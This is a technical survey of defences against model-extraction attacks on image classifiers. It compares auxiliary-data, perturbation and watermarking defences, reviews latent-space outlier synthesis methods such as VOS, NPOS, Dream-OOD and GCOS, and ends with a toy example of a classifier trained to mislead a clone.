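| Adaptive Misinformation | Handwritten digits | Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Handwritten letters (EMNIST Letters) |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Clothing | Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Handwritten digits and letters (EMNIST) |
| Adaptive Misinformation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 17 kinds of flower | Indoor scenes (Indoor67) | ImageNet |
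| DNF | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Images from a generator trained on small ImageNet photographs | Images from the attacker's generator |
| DNF | ImageNet-200 | Indoor scenes (Indoor67) | Everyday objects (Caltech256) |

In several of these tests, the auxiliary data and the queries are similar. Japanese characters and Latin letters are both small greyscale images of handwriting, and ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are both broad collections of photographs. This could make the defence look more effective than it is. A digit classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on one foreign script will probably do the same on another, but a real attacker may send queries that are less like the auxiliary data.

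The results do not follow this pattern closely. Adaptive Misinformation gave its strongest protection to the flower model, although the auxiliary data were images of rooms and the attacker sent photographs of all sorts. Kariyappa and Qureshi also attacked all four models with Jacobian-based augmentation, starting from 150 real examples, so those queries were altered copies of in-distribution images. When this attacker used hard labels, Adaptive Misinformation did only about as well as Prediction Poisoning, or slightly better. The protection may therefore depend more on how closely the queries resemble the victim model's own data than on how closely they resemble the auxiliary data.

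Luan and colleagues trained DNF for ImageNet-200 three times, each with different auxiliary data. Training on indoor scenes held the clone to 56.03% accuracy with soft labels and 48.95% with hard labels. House numbers worked as well (55.51% and 48.73%), even though they look nothing like the everyday objects in the attacker's queries. Generated images did slightly worse with soft labels (59.71%) and about the same with hard labels (49.98%). This is good evidence that DNF does not need auxiliary data that closely matches the attacker's queries, but it comes from one victim model and one set of queries. DNF also trains its early exits to give confident, meaningless answers, so the result may not carry over to defences that rely on outlier exposure.

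### What public datasets leave out

A defender who picks an auxiliary dataset has to guess what attackers will send, and it is hard to tell which images would help them. The CIFAR-10 attacks by Truong and colleagues suggested that the best queries are those closest to the victim model's own data. If that were always true, the defender could concentrate on images that resemble that data.

*Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) found that realistic images do not always make better queries. Against a CIFAR-10 model, photographs of celebrities' faces produced a worse clone than random noise did, while generated images that looked little like the training data worked about as well as CIFAR-100. The paper's explanation is that good queries draw diverse predictions from the victim model, which it measures by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. If the model puts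 most of the faces in the same few classes, the clone learns little about the others. A defender therefore cannot judge a set of images by how natural it looks, but can run the images through the model to see how widely the predictions spread across classes.

Even a large dataset covers very little of the space outside the task. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so about $10^{7398}$ images are possible, while ImageNet contains 1.2 million. Almost all the possible images look like noise, but a defender cannot ignore them, because noise was enough to clone the house-number classifier. The defence has to generalise from its auxiliary examples to everything else. According to *SAME* (2023), which proposes a way to detect attack queries, a detector trained with outlier exposure still mistakes many of these queries for honest ones.

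A broader dataset also includes images that belong to the task. ImageNet, for example, contains dogs, ships and trucks, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Unless the defender removes these images, the two parts of the training objective conflict on them.

Some fields may have no suitable public data. Suppose a hospital wants to protect a model that grades eye disease from retinal scans. Ordinary photographs are easy to find, and training on them would help defend against an attacker who sends ImageNet images, as Orekondy and colleagues did. But a network can tell a holiday photograph from a retinal scan by its colours, and learning to do that may not change its answers to scans from a different clinic. To defend against an attacker who sends such scans, the hospital would need scans that fall outside the task, and privacy rules may keep other clinics from sharing theirs.

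### Protection without any outlying examples

One response is to do without OOD data. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, proposed a defence called MeCo, which makes the victim model answer a randomly altered version of every query. A small network $h_\omega$ takes the query $x$ and some random noise $\varepsilon$ and produces a perturbation of the same size as the image. The user receives

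$$V_\theta\big(x+h_\omega(x,\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The same image gets a different perturbation each time. To keep this from spoiling honest users' answers, Wang and colleagues train the perturbation network and the victim model together:

$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\ \max_{\mu:\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu,P)\le\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\ell\big(V_\theta(x+h_\omega(x,\varepsilon)),y\big)\Big]$$

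The distribution $\mu$ can be anything within a fixed Kullback–Leibler distance $\beta$ of the in-distribution data $P$, and the model trains on the one that gives it the highest loss. This is *distributionally robust optimisation*. MeCo uses this worst case to represent benign test images that differ somewhat from the training images, and does not simulate attack queries.

Each training round has three steps:

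1. The defender takes a batch of training images and moves each one two small steps in a direction that raises the loss. Each step averages the gradients of similar images in the batch and adds a push away from them, so that the shifted images stay varied.
2. The perturbation network adds its noise to the shifted images.
3. The defender updates both networks to reduce the classification loss, plus a penalty on how much the noise changes the victim model's probabilities.

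Training with this loss makes the victim model's answers stable near the training data, but the noise can still change them elsewhere. This protection is a by-product, because no part of the loss rewards a large perturbation or a wrong answer.

The noise is especially harmful to attackers who need to estimate the slope of the victim model's function. The generator attack by Truong and colleagues does this by comparing the losses on an image and on a copy shifted by a small distance $\delta$. Under MeCo the two queries receive different perturbations, $v_1$ and $v_2$, so for a random direction $u$ the attacker computes

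$$\frac{\mathcal L(x+\delta u+v_1)-\mathcal L(x+v_2)}{\delta}\,u$$

Dividing by a small $\delta$ magnifies whatever difference the noise makes. The generator then gets bad directions and stops finding useful queries.

Against this attack, MeCo lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 clone from 87.36% to 51.68%. Against the hard-label attack DFMS-HL, it lowered accuracy only from 84.67% to 76.86%. DFMS-HL trains its generator on losses that the attacker can compute without the victim model's slope, so this gap suggests that much of MeCo's effect comes from spoiling the attacker's estimate of that slope.

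Luan and colleagues' tests with real photographs support the same conclusion, since the attack they used, Knockoff Nets, also needs no gradient. MeCo lowered the accuracy of a bird clone from 55.49% to 51.32% with soft labels and from 31.29% to 29.42% with hard labels. On ImageNet-200 with hard labels, the clone's accuracy fell only from 63.57% to 63.31%. DNF, which does train on OOD data, held the bird clone's accuracy to about 16% with either kind of label.

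MeCo degrades the model only slightly for honest users. The victim model's accuracy fell from 94.91% to 94.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 75.36% on CIFAR-100. The noise changed the probabilities for an average test image by a total of 0.099 on CIFAR-10 and 0.312 on CIFAR-100, out of a maximum of 2. Without the worst-case training, utility would have been more than five points lower. MeCo also barely increases running time. Luan and colleagues timed the CIFAR-10 model at 10.12 seconds undefended and 10.36 seconds with MeCo.

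Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks adapted to the defence, but neither tests it well. An attacker who added their own random perturbations got a CIFAR-10 clone with 25.79% accuracy, half what they would have got by ignoring the defence. An attacker who kept the soft-label method but used only hard labels got 41.23%, whereas a sensible attacker would switch to DFMS-HL and get 76.86%.

### Noise in the weights

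Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*, added simulated OOD data and applied noise to the model instead of the query. Their defence, AAUG ("attack-aware and uncertainty-guided"), randomly perturbs the victim model's weights as it answers. During training, the defender makes these perturbations as large as possible on simulated OOD inputs and as small as possible on the real training data. The defender also accounts for the attack itself in a further training objective.

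Unlike MeCo, AAUG is explicitly designed to make the model unstable on outlying inputs. Wang and colleagues report that AAUG significantly lowers clone accuracy under both soft-label and hard-label attacks and runs much more efficiently than earlier defences.

### Images from an untrained generator

MeCo requires the defender to train the victim model from scratch, whereas *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking* (Wang, Wu and Huang, 2024) fine-tunes a model that is already trained. Like MeCo, this defence adds a random pattern to each query. The paper calls the pattern a *watermark*, although the word usually means a hidden mark that helps an owner prove theft afterwards. It calls the watermark "active" because it is meant to prevent the theft.

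The OOD samples come from an untrained generator. For each sample, the defender draws the generator's weights $\theta_G$ from a normal distribution, draws a random input $z$, and takes the image $G(z;\theta_G)$. Redrawing the weights lets the defender sample from endlessly many image distributions instead of the single one that fixed weights would give. The defender doesn't need to collect images or guess the attacker's dataset. But an untrained generator is unlikely to produce recognisable objects, so the variety is probably in textures and patterns.

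Fine-tuning then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\log V_y(x+w)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x),V(x+w)\big)\big]$$

where $w$ is the watermark and $A$ now stands for the generated images. The left-hand term keeps the answers to real training images correct after the watermark is added. The right-hand term makes the watermark change the answers to generated images as much as possible.

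A small network, with less than 1% as many parameters as the victim model, produces the watermarks from the query and random noise. The method is Bayesian in that it learns a distribution of suitable watermarks for each image. In each round, the defender samples several watermarks, works out how to change them to raise the objective, and adds a force that pushes them apart so they do not all become the same pattern. The defender then adjusts the watermark network and the victim model. Adjusting the victim model is necessary because its accuracy was 89.76% on CIFAR-10 and 65.32% on CIFAR-100 when Wang and colleagues kept it fixed, compared with 94.25% and 75.65% after fine-tuning.

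Wang and colleagues prove that the best possible clone learns the average of the victim model's answers over all watermarks, so an attacker with enough queries can average out the randomness. The protection therefore depends on the average answer having a large systematic error.

They also offer a theorem that is meant to guarantee a poor clone. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the clone's loss exceeds the victim model's on in-distribution data. Then

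$$\Delta\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x),V(x+w)\big)\big]+H-4\,\ell_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(A,P)$$

where $H$ is the average entropy of the answers without a watermark, $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest loss the theorem allows, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A larger change in the answers raises the bound, as intended. But the proof also implies that the KL term and $H$ together cannot exceed $\ell_{\max}$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $\ell_{\max}\,(1-4\,\mathrm{TV})$, which is positive only if the distance is below a quarter. For generated patterns and real photographs it should be close to 1, and the theorem then rules out nothing, not even a perfect clone. It also assumes that the attacker draws queries from the same distribution $A$ that the defender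 simulated. The case for the defence has to rest on the experiments.

### Comparing the simulations

The papers on MeCo, active watermarking and DNF report the same figures for the undefended model, so their results are easy to compare. Soft-label results are for the generator attack by Truong and colleagues, and hard-label results are for DFMS-HL. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the clone is a ResNet-18.

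| Defence | Source of OOD samples | CIFAR-10 clone, soft / hard | CIFAR-100 clone, soft / hard | Victim, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.36 / 84.67 | 58.72 / 72.57 | 94.91 / 76.71 |
| MeCo | None | 51.68 / 76.86 | 29.57 / 59.30 | 94.17 / 75.36 |
| Active watermarking | Generator with random weights | 46.57 / 73.93 | 23.95 / 55.38 | 94.31 / 75.78 |
| DNF | Generator trained on photographs | 53.91 / 76.51 | 18.03 / 52.98 | 94.34 / 78.73 |

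The hard-label attack is the attacker's best option against all three defences on each dataset. Under that attack, active watermarking improves on MeCo by about three points on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues credit this to explicit training on OOD data, which MeCo lacks. Their explanation is plausible, but the fine-tuning procedure also changed, and repeated runs vary by about two points. With MobileNetV2 as the clone network, MeCo did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, holding clone accuracy to 71.22% compared with 71.97% for active watermarking. Untrained generators therefore seem to supply useful OOD data, but the gain over using none is small.

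There is also no clear winner between random patterns and a generator trained on photographs. Active watermarking did better on CIFAR-10 and DNF did better on CIFAR-100, but DNF also has early exits, which could account for the difference. Zhenyi Wang is a lead author of all three papers, so independent tests would be valuable.

Active watermarking's clearest advantage is its short training time. Fine-tuning took 0.72 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.68 hours for MeCo. A company that already has a trained model would save that time, but a company starting from nothing would have to train one first. Since MeCo takes about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training, the two totals would then be much closer. Both defences answered the CIFAR-10 test queries in about six seconds, whereas Prediction Poisoning took 224 seconds.

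Wang and colleagues tested active watermarking against a much better-informed attacker than MeCo faced. The attacker trained ten substitute models on parts of ImageNet, each with the same defence, to obtain ten watermark networks. For every query, the attacker averaged the ten networks' watermarks and added the result to the clone's input to imitate what the victim model had seen. The CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy rose from 46.57% to 52.68%, still well below the 73.93% that DFMS-HL reached with no knowledge of the defence.

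Wang and colleagues report results for active watermarking against attacks with real images only when it is combined with the diverse ensemble. Against Knockoff Nets, adding watermarks to the ensemble lowered clone accuracy from 68.50% to 60.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.16% to 34.67% on CIFAR-100. These gains are useful, but they do not show how well watermarking would protect a single model against such attacks.

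### Images close to the real data

All these defences aim to leave answers unchanged on in-distribution data, and the answers also change little on data somewhat outside that distribution. Wang and colleagues measured this for active watermarking with CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs. The CIFAR-10 victim model was 75.28% accurate on it without a defence and 74.56% accurate with watermarks. They present this as a benefit for honest users whose pictures differ a little from the training data, but an attacker could send the same pictures and get answers almost as accurate as an undefended model's.

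MeCo has the same weakness. Its designers found that it protects less as the attacker's queries get closer to the training data, because the perturbation network learns to add less noise there. Adding OOD samples would help only if some fell close to the training data, and random patterns from an untrained generator almost certainly do not. Public datasets may contain such samples by accident, as ImageNet does for CIFAR-10, but then some of the images belong to the task.

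Attackers can now make realistic queries without collecting photographs. *DiMEx* (2026) describes an attack that makes its queries with a pretrained image generator, and argues that traditional OOD-based defences fail because the queries look like natural images.

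## How are synthetic samples drawn from low-likelihood regions of a latent space?

Public photographs and random patterns often miss the region just outside the real data. To sample from that region, *outlier synthesis* fits a model to the in-distribution data and draws points from the model's low-likelihood regions. Researchers developed it for OOD detection, where a model must recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as a moose on the road when a car's vision system was trained only on vehicles and road signs. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, describes the aim as predicting accurately inside the distribution while reliably handling data from outside it. A defender against extraction has similar aims, but the experiments on outlier synthesis measure detection, not clone accuracy.

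### Latent space and likelihood

An image classifier computes a vector at each layer, and its last layer computes the class scores from the vector in the *penultimate* layer. That vector is the image's *features* or *embedding*, and the space of these vectors is a *latent space*. The main network in Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, has 128 features in its penultimate layer, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Training moves the features of images in the same class close together. Shifting a photograph of a beagle by a few pixels changes most of the pixel values but should hardly change the features.

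*Likelihood* in this research means the probability density that a model of the in-distribution data gives to a point. A low-likelihood region is the set of points whose density falls below a chosen threshold. The probability of finding a sample in a region is the density multiplied by the region's volume, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions the volume can matter more than the density.

### Virtual Outlier Synthesis

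Generating realistic outliers pixel by pixel is difficult, so Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generated features instead. They assumed that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud with its own centre, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Virtual Outlier Synthesis, or VOS, then has four steps, which run repeatedly during training:

1. Store the penultimate-layer features $h(x)$ of recent training examples in a queue for each class, replacing the oldest as new ones arrive.
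2. Compute the mean of each class $k$ and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}h(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)^{\top}$$

3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian, $v\sim\mathcal N(\hat\mu_k,\hat\Sigma)$.
4. Keep the vectors whose density is below a threshold $\epsilon$:

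$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\hat\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\Big(-\tfrac12(v-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)\Big)<\epsilon$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of stored examples in class $k$, $N$ is the total, and $m$ is the number of features. The density depends on $v$ only through $(v-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)$, the squared *Mahalanobis distance*. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the class mean, measured in standard deviations along each axis of the cloud. A threshold on density is therefore a threshold on distance. VOS keeps the samples that lie outside an ellipsoid around the class mean, and lowering $\epsilon$ enlarges this ellipsoid.

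Densities in high-dimensional spaces are extremely small, so $\epsilon$ is hard to choose directly. Du and colleagues set it by rank, keeping the $t$ least likely of the 10,000 draws. In their main experiments $t$ was 1, so they kept only the least likely draw from each class.

The outlier goes straight into the network's last layer, which computes class scores $f_k$ as it would for a real image. Du and colleagues use these scores to compute the *energy*, $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$, which is low when at least one class has a high score. A small extra network learns to tell real examples from synthetic ones by their energy. Du and colleagues added this training only after two-thirds of the iterations, because the classes are not separate enough at the start for the Gaussians to fit.

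Detection research commonly uses two measures. The first, here called the *miss rate*, is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the cut-off accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. (Hendrycks and colleagues' figures count the opposite error, real images wrongly flagged as OOD.) The second, *AUROC*, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD one, which is 50% for guessing.

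Du and colleagues trained an object detector on photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object and tested it on other kinds. Compared with the energy score without synthetic outliers, VOS lowered the miss rate from 56.89% to 47.53% and raised AUROC from 83.69% to 88.70%. Outlier exposure with real photographs reached an AUROC of 90.18%, only slightly higher than VOS with synthetic outliers. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the miss rate fell from 33.01% to 24.87%, while accuracy fell only from 94.84% to 94.68%.

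Some of this benefit does not depend on modelling the data. When Du and colleagues used plain Gaussian noise as the outlying features, AUROC was 85.98%, a gain nearly half as large as that from VOS. Adding noise to real features gave 68.02%, far worse than using no outliers, perhaps because those samples stayed too close to the real data.

Performance also varied with the threshold $t$. AUROC was 83.41% when VOS kept only the least likely draw and 74.33% when it kept the ten least likely, which suggests that more extreme outliers work better. But raising $t$ also increases the number of outliers, so the test does not isolate the effect of distance. The OOD images in this test were speckled copies of ordinary photographs, and the best distance for detecting unfamiliar objects could be different.

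### A 1% cut-off in 512 dimensions

How far out the least likely samples lie depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. In two dimensions, the probability that a sample falls beyond radius $r$ is $e^{-r^2/2}$. Setting this to 0.01 gives

$$r=\sqrt{2\ln 100}\approx 3.03$$

Half of all samples lie within 1.18 of the centre. The least likely 1% are at least 2.6 times that far out, which makes them easy to spot on a scatter plot.

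In 512 dimensions, the squared radius is the sum of 512 independent squares that average 1 each. This sum has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around a radius of $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$. The least likely 1% begin at a radius of about 24.3, only 7% further out than a typical sample. The least likely sample in 10,000, which is the one VOS keeps, lies at about 25.3, or 12% further out.

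A sample at the 1% cut-off is also only slightly farther from an ordinary sample than two ordinary samples are from each other, at a distance of about 33 rather than 32. Its density is more than $10^{16}$ times lower than that of a typical sample, but this ratio comes from tiny excesses in hundreds of coordinates. If a network decoded the vector into an image, a person might see nothing unusual.

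More basically, a low-likelihood sample need not differ from real data, because one real sample in a hundred also lies beyond the 1% cut-off. If the features of beagles were Gaussian, the outliers that VOS draws for that class would have the same distribution as the features of the rarest real beagles. Training the model to reject these outliers would teach it to reject unusual inputs from honest users. VOS can produce true outliers only because the Gaussian describes the data imperfectly, or because the cut-off is so strict that hardly any real example lies beyond it.

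High likelihood is equally unreliable as a sign that a vector is typical. The density peaks at the centre, where it is about $10^{111}$ times higher than at the typical radius. Yet only about one sample in 12,000 lies within a radius of 20, because the volume of a thin shell grows in proportion to $r^{511}$, which leaves almost no volume near the centre. A vector at the centre is like an average of all beagles, which has a higher likelihood than any real beagle but resembles none of them. A method that keeps only low-likelihood samples never produces such vectors, so the model isn't trained to reject them.

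The same arithmetic applies to a Gaussian of any shape if Mahalanobis distance replaces the radius.

### Sampling around real examples

VOS tests each outlier only against the class that produced it. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues point out that a vector on the edge of one class can be quite likely under another (*Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, 2023). When they checked each outlier against every class and discarded such vectors, the miss rate fell from 48.22% to 45.59%, but training time rose from 2.43 hours to 7.38.

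Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, gave up the Gaussian model of each class. Their method, NPOS, judges how crowded a region is by the distance from a point $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ among the training features, all scaled to length one:

$$d_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

A large distance stands in for a low density. NPOS uses it twice:

1. In each class, find the real examples with the largest $d_k$. These are the boundary points (200 per class on CIFAR-100, with $k=300$).
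2. Around each boundary point, draw many candidates from a small Gaussian, $v\sim\mathcal N(h(x_i),\sigma^2 I)$.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest $d_k$.

Starting from boundary points saves work because most candidates around ordinary examples would fall in crowded regions. On CIFAR-100, NPOS had an average miss rate of 40.77% across five OOD datasets, compared with 68.18% for VOS.

NPOS differs from VOS in both its sampling and its classifier loss. The NPOS loss pulls each class into a tight cluster. Tao and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using a pretrained image model. The miss rate was 19.16% for VOS, 15.08% for VOS with the NPOS loss, and 5.76% for NPOS, so most of the gain came from the sampling. The sampling mattered much less on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. NPOS had a miss rate of 37.93% there, against 41.32%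 for VOS with the NPOS loss, and the AUROC values were practically equal at 91.22% and 91.19%.

One of the two settings that control how far out NPOS samples is the variance $\sigma^2$, which Tao and colleagues varied from 0.01 to 10. Moderate values gave similar results and very large ones did worse. They attribute the worse results to outliers overlapping with real data, but that seems doubtful. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $m$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt m$, which is about 72 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and $m$ is 512. Unless the feature vectors are very long, such a sample should land far from every class, where it is too easy to recognise to be much use in training.

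The other setting is the number of candidates per boundary point. With more candidates, the one selected should be more extreme. The miss rate was 19.26% with 600 candidates, 5.76% with 1,000 and 10.59% with 1,400. Variation between training runs may account for much of this difference. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian, the furthest of 1,400 draws lies less than 1% further out than the furthest of 600, which is unlikely to explain such a large change in the miss rate.

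### From vectors to images

The outliers from VOS and NPOS are vectors that people can't inspect, and they enter the network too late to train its earlier layers directly. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) turned latent outliers into images in *Dream the Impossible*. Their method, Dream-OOD, uses Stable Diffusion, a *diffusion model* that starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. A vector that encodes a text prompt steers the process.

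For this to work, the outliers have to lie in the space of prompt vectors. Du and colleagues therefore trained an image encoder to give each photograph an embedding $z$ close to the vector $T(y)$ for the name of its class, by minimising

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(T(y)^{\top}z/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(T(y_j)^{\top}z/\tau\big)}$$

where the sum runs over all class names and $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how tightly the classes cluster. They then sampled outliers around boundary points in the same way as NPOS, put each sampled vector in place of the class name in the prompt, and let Stable Diffusion draw the result. This produced 1,000 images per class.

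On ImageNet-100, the average miss rate was 38.76% with Dream-OOD, 44.00% with NPOS and 49.02% with VOS. VOS was no better than the energy score without outliers, at 48.68%. On CIFAR-100, the average miss rates were 40.31% for Dream-OOD, 46.68% for NPOS and 73.98% for VOS.

Images from other categories can make poor outliers. When Du and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100, AUROC was 87.84%, compared with 92.02% for Dream-OOD and 89.46% for the energy score with no outliers. Averaging the vectors of two class names gave a higher AUROC of 90.82%, although it easily produced images that still belonged to one of the classes.

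The pictures also show the effect of distance. As Du and colleagues raised the variance, images that began close to jellyfish or ladybirds gradually turned into other things. Detection was best at a mild variance. At 0.2, the largest they tried, the images were too unlike the real data to help the model draw a tight boundary. With a very small variance, the images are too similar to the real data. Du and colleagues used one deliberately, around central examples instead of boundary points, to make extra training images of the known classes, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.28% to 88.46%. A defender who treated such images as outliers would be training the model against its own task.

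Dream-OOD needs no auxiliary dataset, but it still depends on outside data because Stable Diffusion was trained on 5 billion captioned images. A defender in a specialised field cannot assume that Stable Diffusion represents that field well.

### The tails of generative models

Some generative models have latent variables with a known distribution, so a defender can draw rare samples more directly. A *variational autoencoder* has an encoder that compresses an image into a region of latent space and a decoder that reconstructs the image. Training pushes the latent vectors towards a standard Gaussian, so a defender can draw one with an unusually large radius and decode it. Much as in the 512-dimensional example, a latent vector from the outermost 1% is only slightly longer than usual, and the decoded image may look ordinary. Kumar and colleagues add that a variational autoencoder gives only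 a lower bound on a sample's density, so ranking samples by likelihood is approximate.

A *normalising flow* gives the density exactly. It is an invertible network $f$ that maps a data vector $u$ to a latent vector with a standard Gaussian distribution, so that

$$p(u)=p_{\mathcal N}\big(f(u)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f(u)}{\partial u}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much the flow expands or compresses the space around $u$. If the flow spreads part of the latent space over a large volume of data space, a sample from that part can be unlikely even when its latent vector has an ordinary length. Computing $p(u)$ is therefore safer than relying on the latent radius.

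Kumar and colleagues fitted a flow to the features of all classes together, which avoids generating outliers that are rare for one class but common for another. They drew latent vectors, mapped them back through $f^{-1}$, computed their densities and kept the least likely ones. With the same network as VOS, this lowered the miss rate from 47.77% to 44.15%.

Their tests suggest that outliers work best at a moderate distance from the real data. When they kept one outlier and drew more candidates to choose it from, detection improved and then declined. They think the selected outlier eventually lies too far from the data to help define the boundary. Keeping more outliers from a fixed pool of 200 candidates also made detection worse, because some of the additional ones lay well inside the real data.

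Kumar and colleagues also tried to place outliers exactly on the boundary. They started with samples from the flow and moved them down the gradient of the log-density until their average density matched that of the least likely real example. This did worse than keeping the least likely draws. They suggest that outliers confined to the boundary do not teach the model about the space beyond it, so varying their distance seems useful.

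According to *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021), flows fail to detect OOD inputs because their latent vectors directly encode local features of the input. Low-likelihood samples from a flow trained on pixels might therefore show unusual textures more often than unusual objects. A flow trained on a classifier's features may have this problem less, since those features already summarise the content of the image.

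Diffusion models can also produce rare samples that are genuine members of a class. Du and colleagues describe a sampler by Sehwag and colleagues that steers a diffusion model towards low-density regions while keeping each image faithful to its class. Its images would be useful for training a classifier to recognise unusual beagles, but harmful as OOD training data.

### Near and far outliers

*Near outliers* come from the same domain as the training data, such as a Labrador shown to a classifier trained on golden retrievers and other breeds, but not Labradors. *Far outliers* come from a different domain, such as bedrooms or textures shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that most research tests far outliers, even though near outliers are more likely to cause serious failures in practice.

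Their method, GCOS, is designed for near outliers. For each class it finds the directions in which the features vary least, by setting aside the directions that together explain 90% of the variance. It then starts at the class mean $\mu$ and moves along one of the remaining directions $v$:

$$z=\mu+\alpha v$$

GCOS searches for the values of $\alpha$ at which the Mahalanobis distance equals the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out real examples, then picks $\alpha$ at random between these two values. The percentiles correspond to the customary 5% and 1% significance levels in statistics, and Karzanov and Detyniecki use them as defaults without tuning for each dataset.

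This range is much closer to the mean than VOS's one-in-10,000 cut-off, but the samples can look less like real data. In a Gaussian with 128 features, a real example at the 95th percentile has a Mahalanobis distance of about 12.5, made up of small deviations in all 128 directions. A GCOS sample at the same distance deviates in only one direction, by 12.5 standard deviations. Both have the same likelihood, yet no real example would look like the GCOS sample. Choosing the direction deliberately therefore avoids the problem that random samples from the tail resemble ordinary data.

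Karzanov and Detyniecki compared several methods on four kinds of near outlier: digits in the wrong colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial products and retinal scans with other eye diseases. NCIS is a successor to Dream-OOD that models the shape of each class with a more flexible network. The figures are AUROC percentages.

| Method | Digits | Dog breeds | Products | Retinal scans |
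|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic outliers | 85.60 | 88.35 | 94.86 | 69.74 |
| VOS | 94.71 | 99.25 | 80.37 | 70.52 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.00 | 79.00 | 94.69 | 73.35 |
| NCIS | 96.72 | 99.35 | 96.50 | 75.29 |
| GCOS, main result | 99.50 | 99.55 | 95.61 | 79.23 |
| GCOS, mean of five runs | 92.90 | 97.39 | 98.71 | 76.60 |

Poorly placed outliers can lower AUROC. VOS reduced it by more than fourteen points on industrial products, and Dream-OOD reduced it by more than nine on dog breeds. GCOS looks like the best method in three of the four main results, but its five-run averages for digits and dog breeds are below the figures for VOS and NCIS. Without repeated runs of the other methods, the ranking is uncertain.

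GCOS has no clear advantage over sampling from Gaussians on far outliers. Across four OOD datasets, both methods averaged 90.77% AUROC with a CIFAR-10 classifier. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the Gaussian method averaged 80.76% and GCOS averaged 78.47%.

The test on retinal scans is the closest match to the case of a hospital that wants to protect a model for grading eye disease. Averaged over five runs, a model trained with GCOS wrongly classified 80% of the scans with other diseases as familiar, compared with 81.5% for a model trained without synthetic outliers.

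## How do these samples teach a model to mislead a copy and stay accurate?

The defended model must detect outliers and also answer them in a way that degrades a clone trained on those answers. No published defence appears to train for this on samples from low-likelihood regions of a latent space. The closest methods, DNF (by Luan and colleagues) and active watermarking, both train on generated images. Other recent work relies on collected data. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects neural networks that process graphs, gives the defender an auxiliary OOD dataset that differs from the attacker's queries. A defender could build the latent-space method from published techniques, but nobody has measured how well they work together.

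### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. Inputs of class A lie near −1 and inputs of class B near +1, so the correct rule is A for negative numbers and B for positive ones. An attacker who does not know where the real inputs lie queries the model at −4 and +4. An undefended model would answer A and B, and the clone would learn the correct rule from two inputs far from the real ones.

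The defender therefore trains the model to swap its answers far from the data. One model that does this answers B whenever the score

$$s(x)=x\,(9-x^2)$$

is positive. The score is −8 at −1 and +8 at +1, so real inputs get the right class. At −4 it is +28 and at +4 it is −28, so both attack queries get the wrong one. The score changes sign at −3, 0 and +3. This rule is more complicated than the true one, and the model needs spare capacity to learn it. Guo and colleagues rely on the same property in their defence, arguing that neural networks have enough surplus parameters to behave differently on different kinds of data.

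Let the clone be linear, with the score $wx+b$ and the usual classification loss. The two queries mirror each other, so $b$ stays at zero and the average loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{4w}\big)$$

This decreases as $w$ decreases, so training makes $w$ negative. The clone then assigns −1 to class B and +1 to class A. It fits every query but misclassifies every real input, all of which the defended model classifies correctly.

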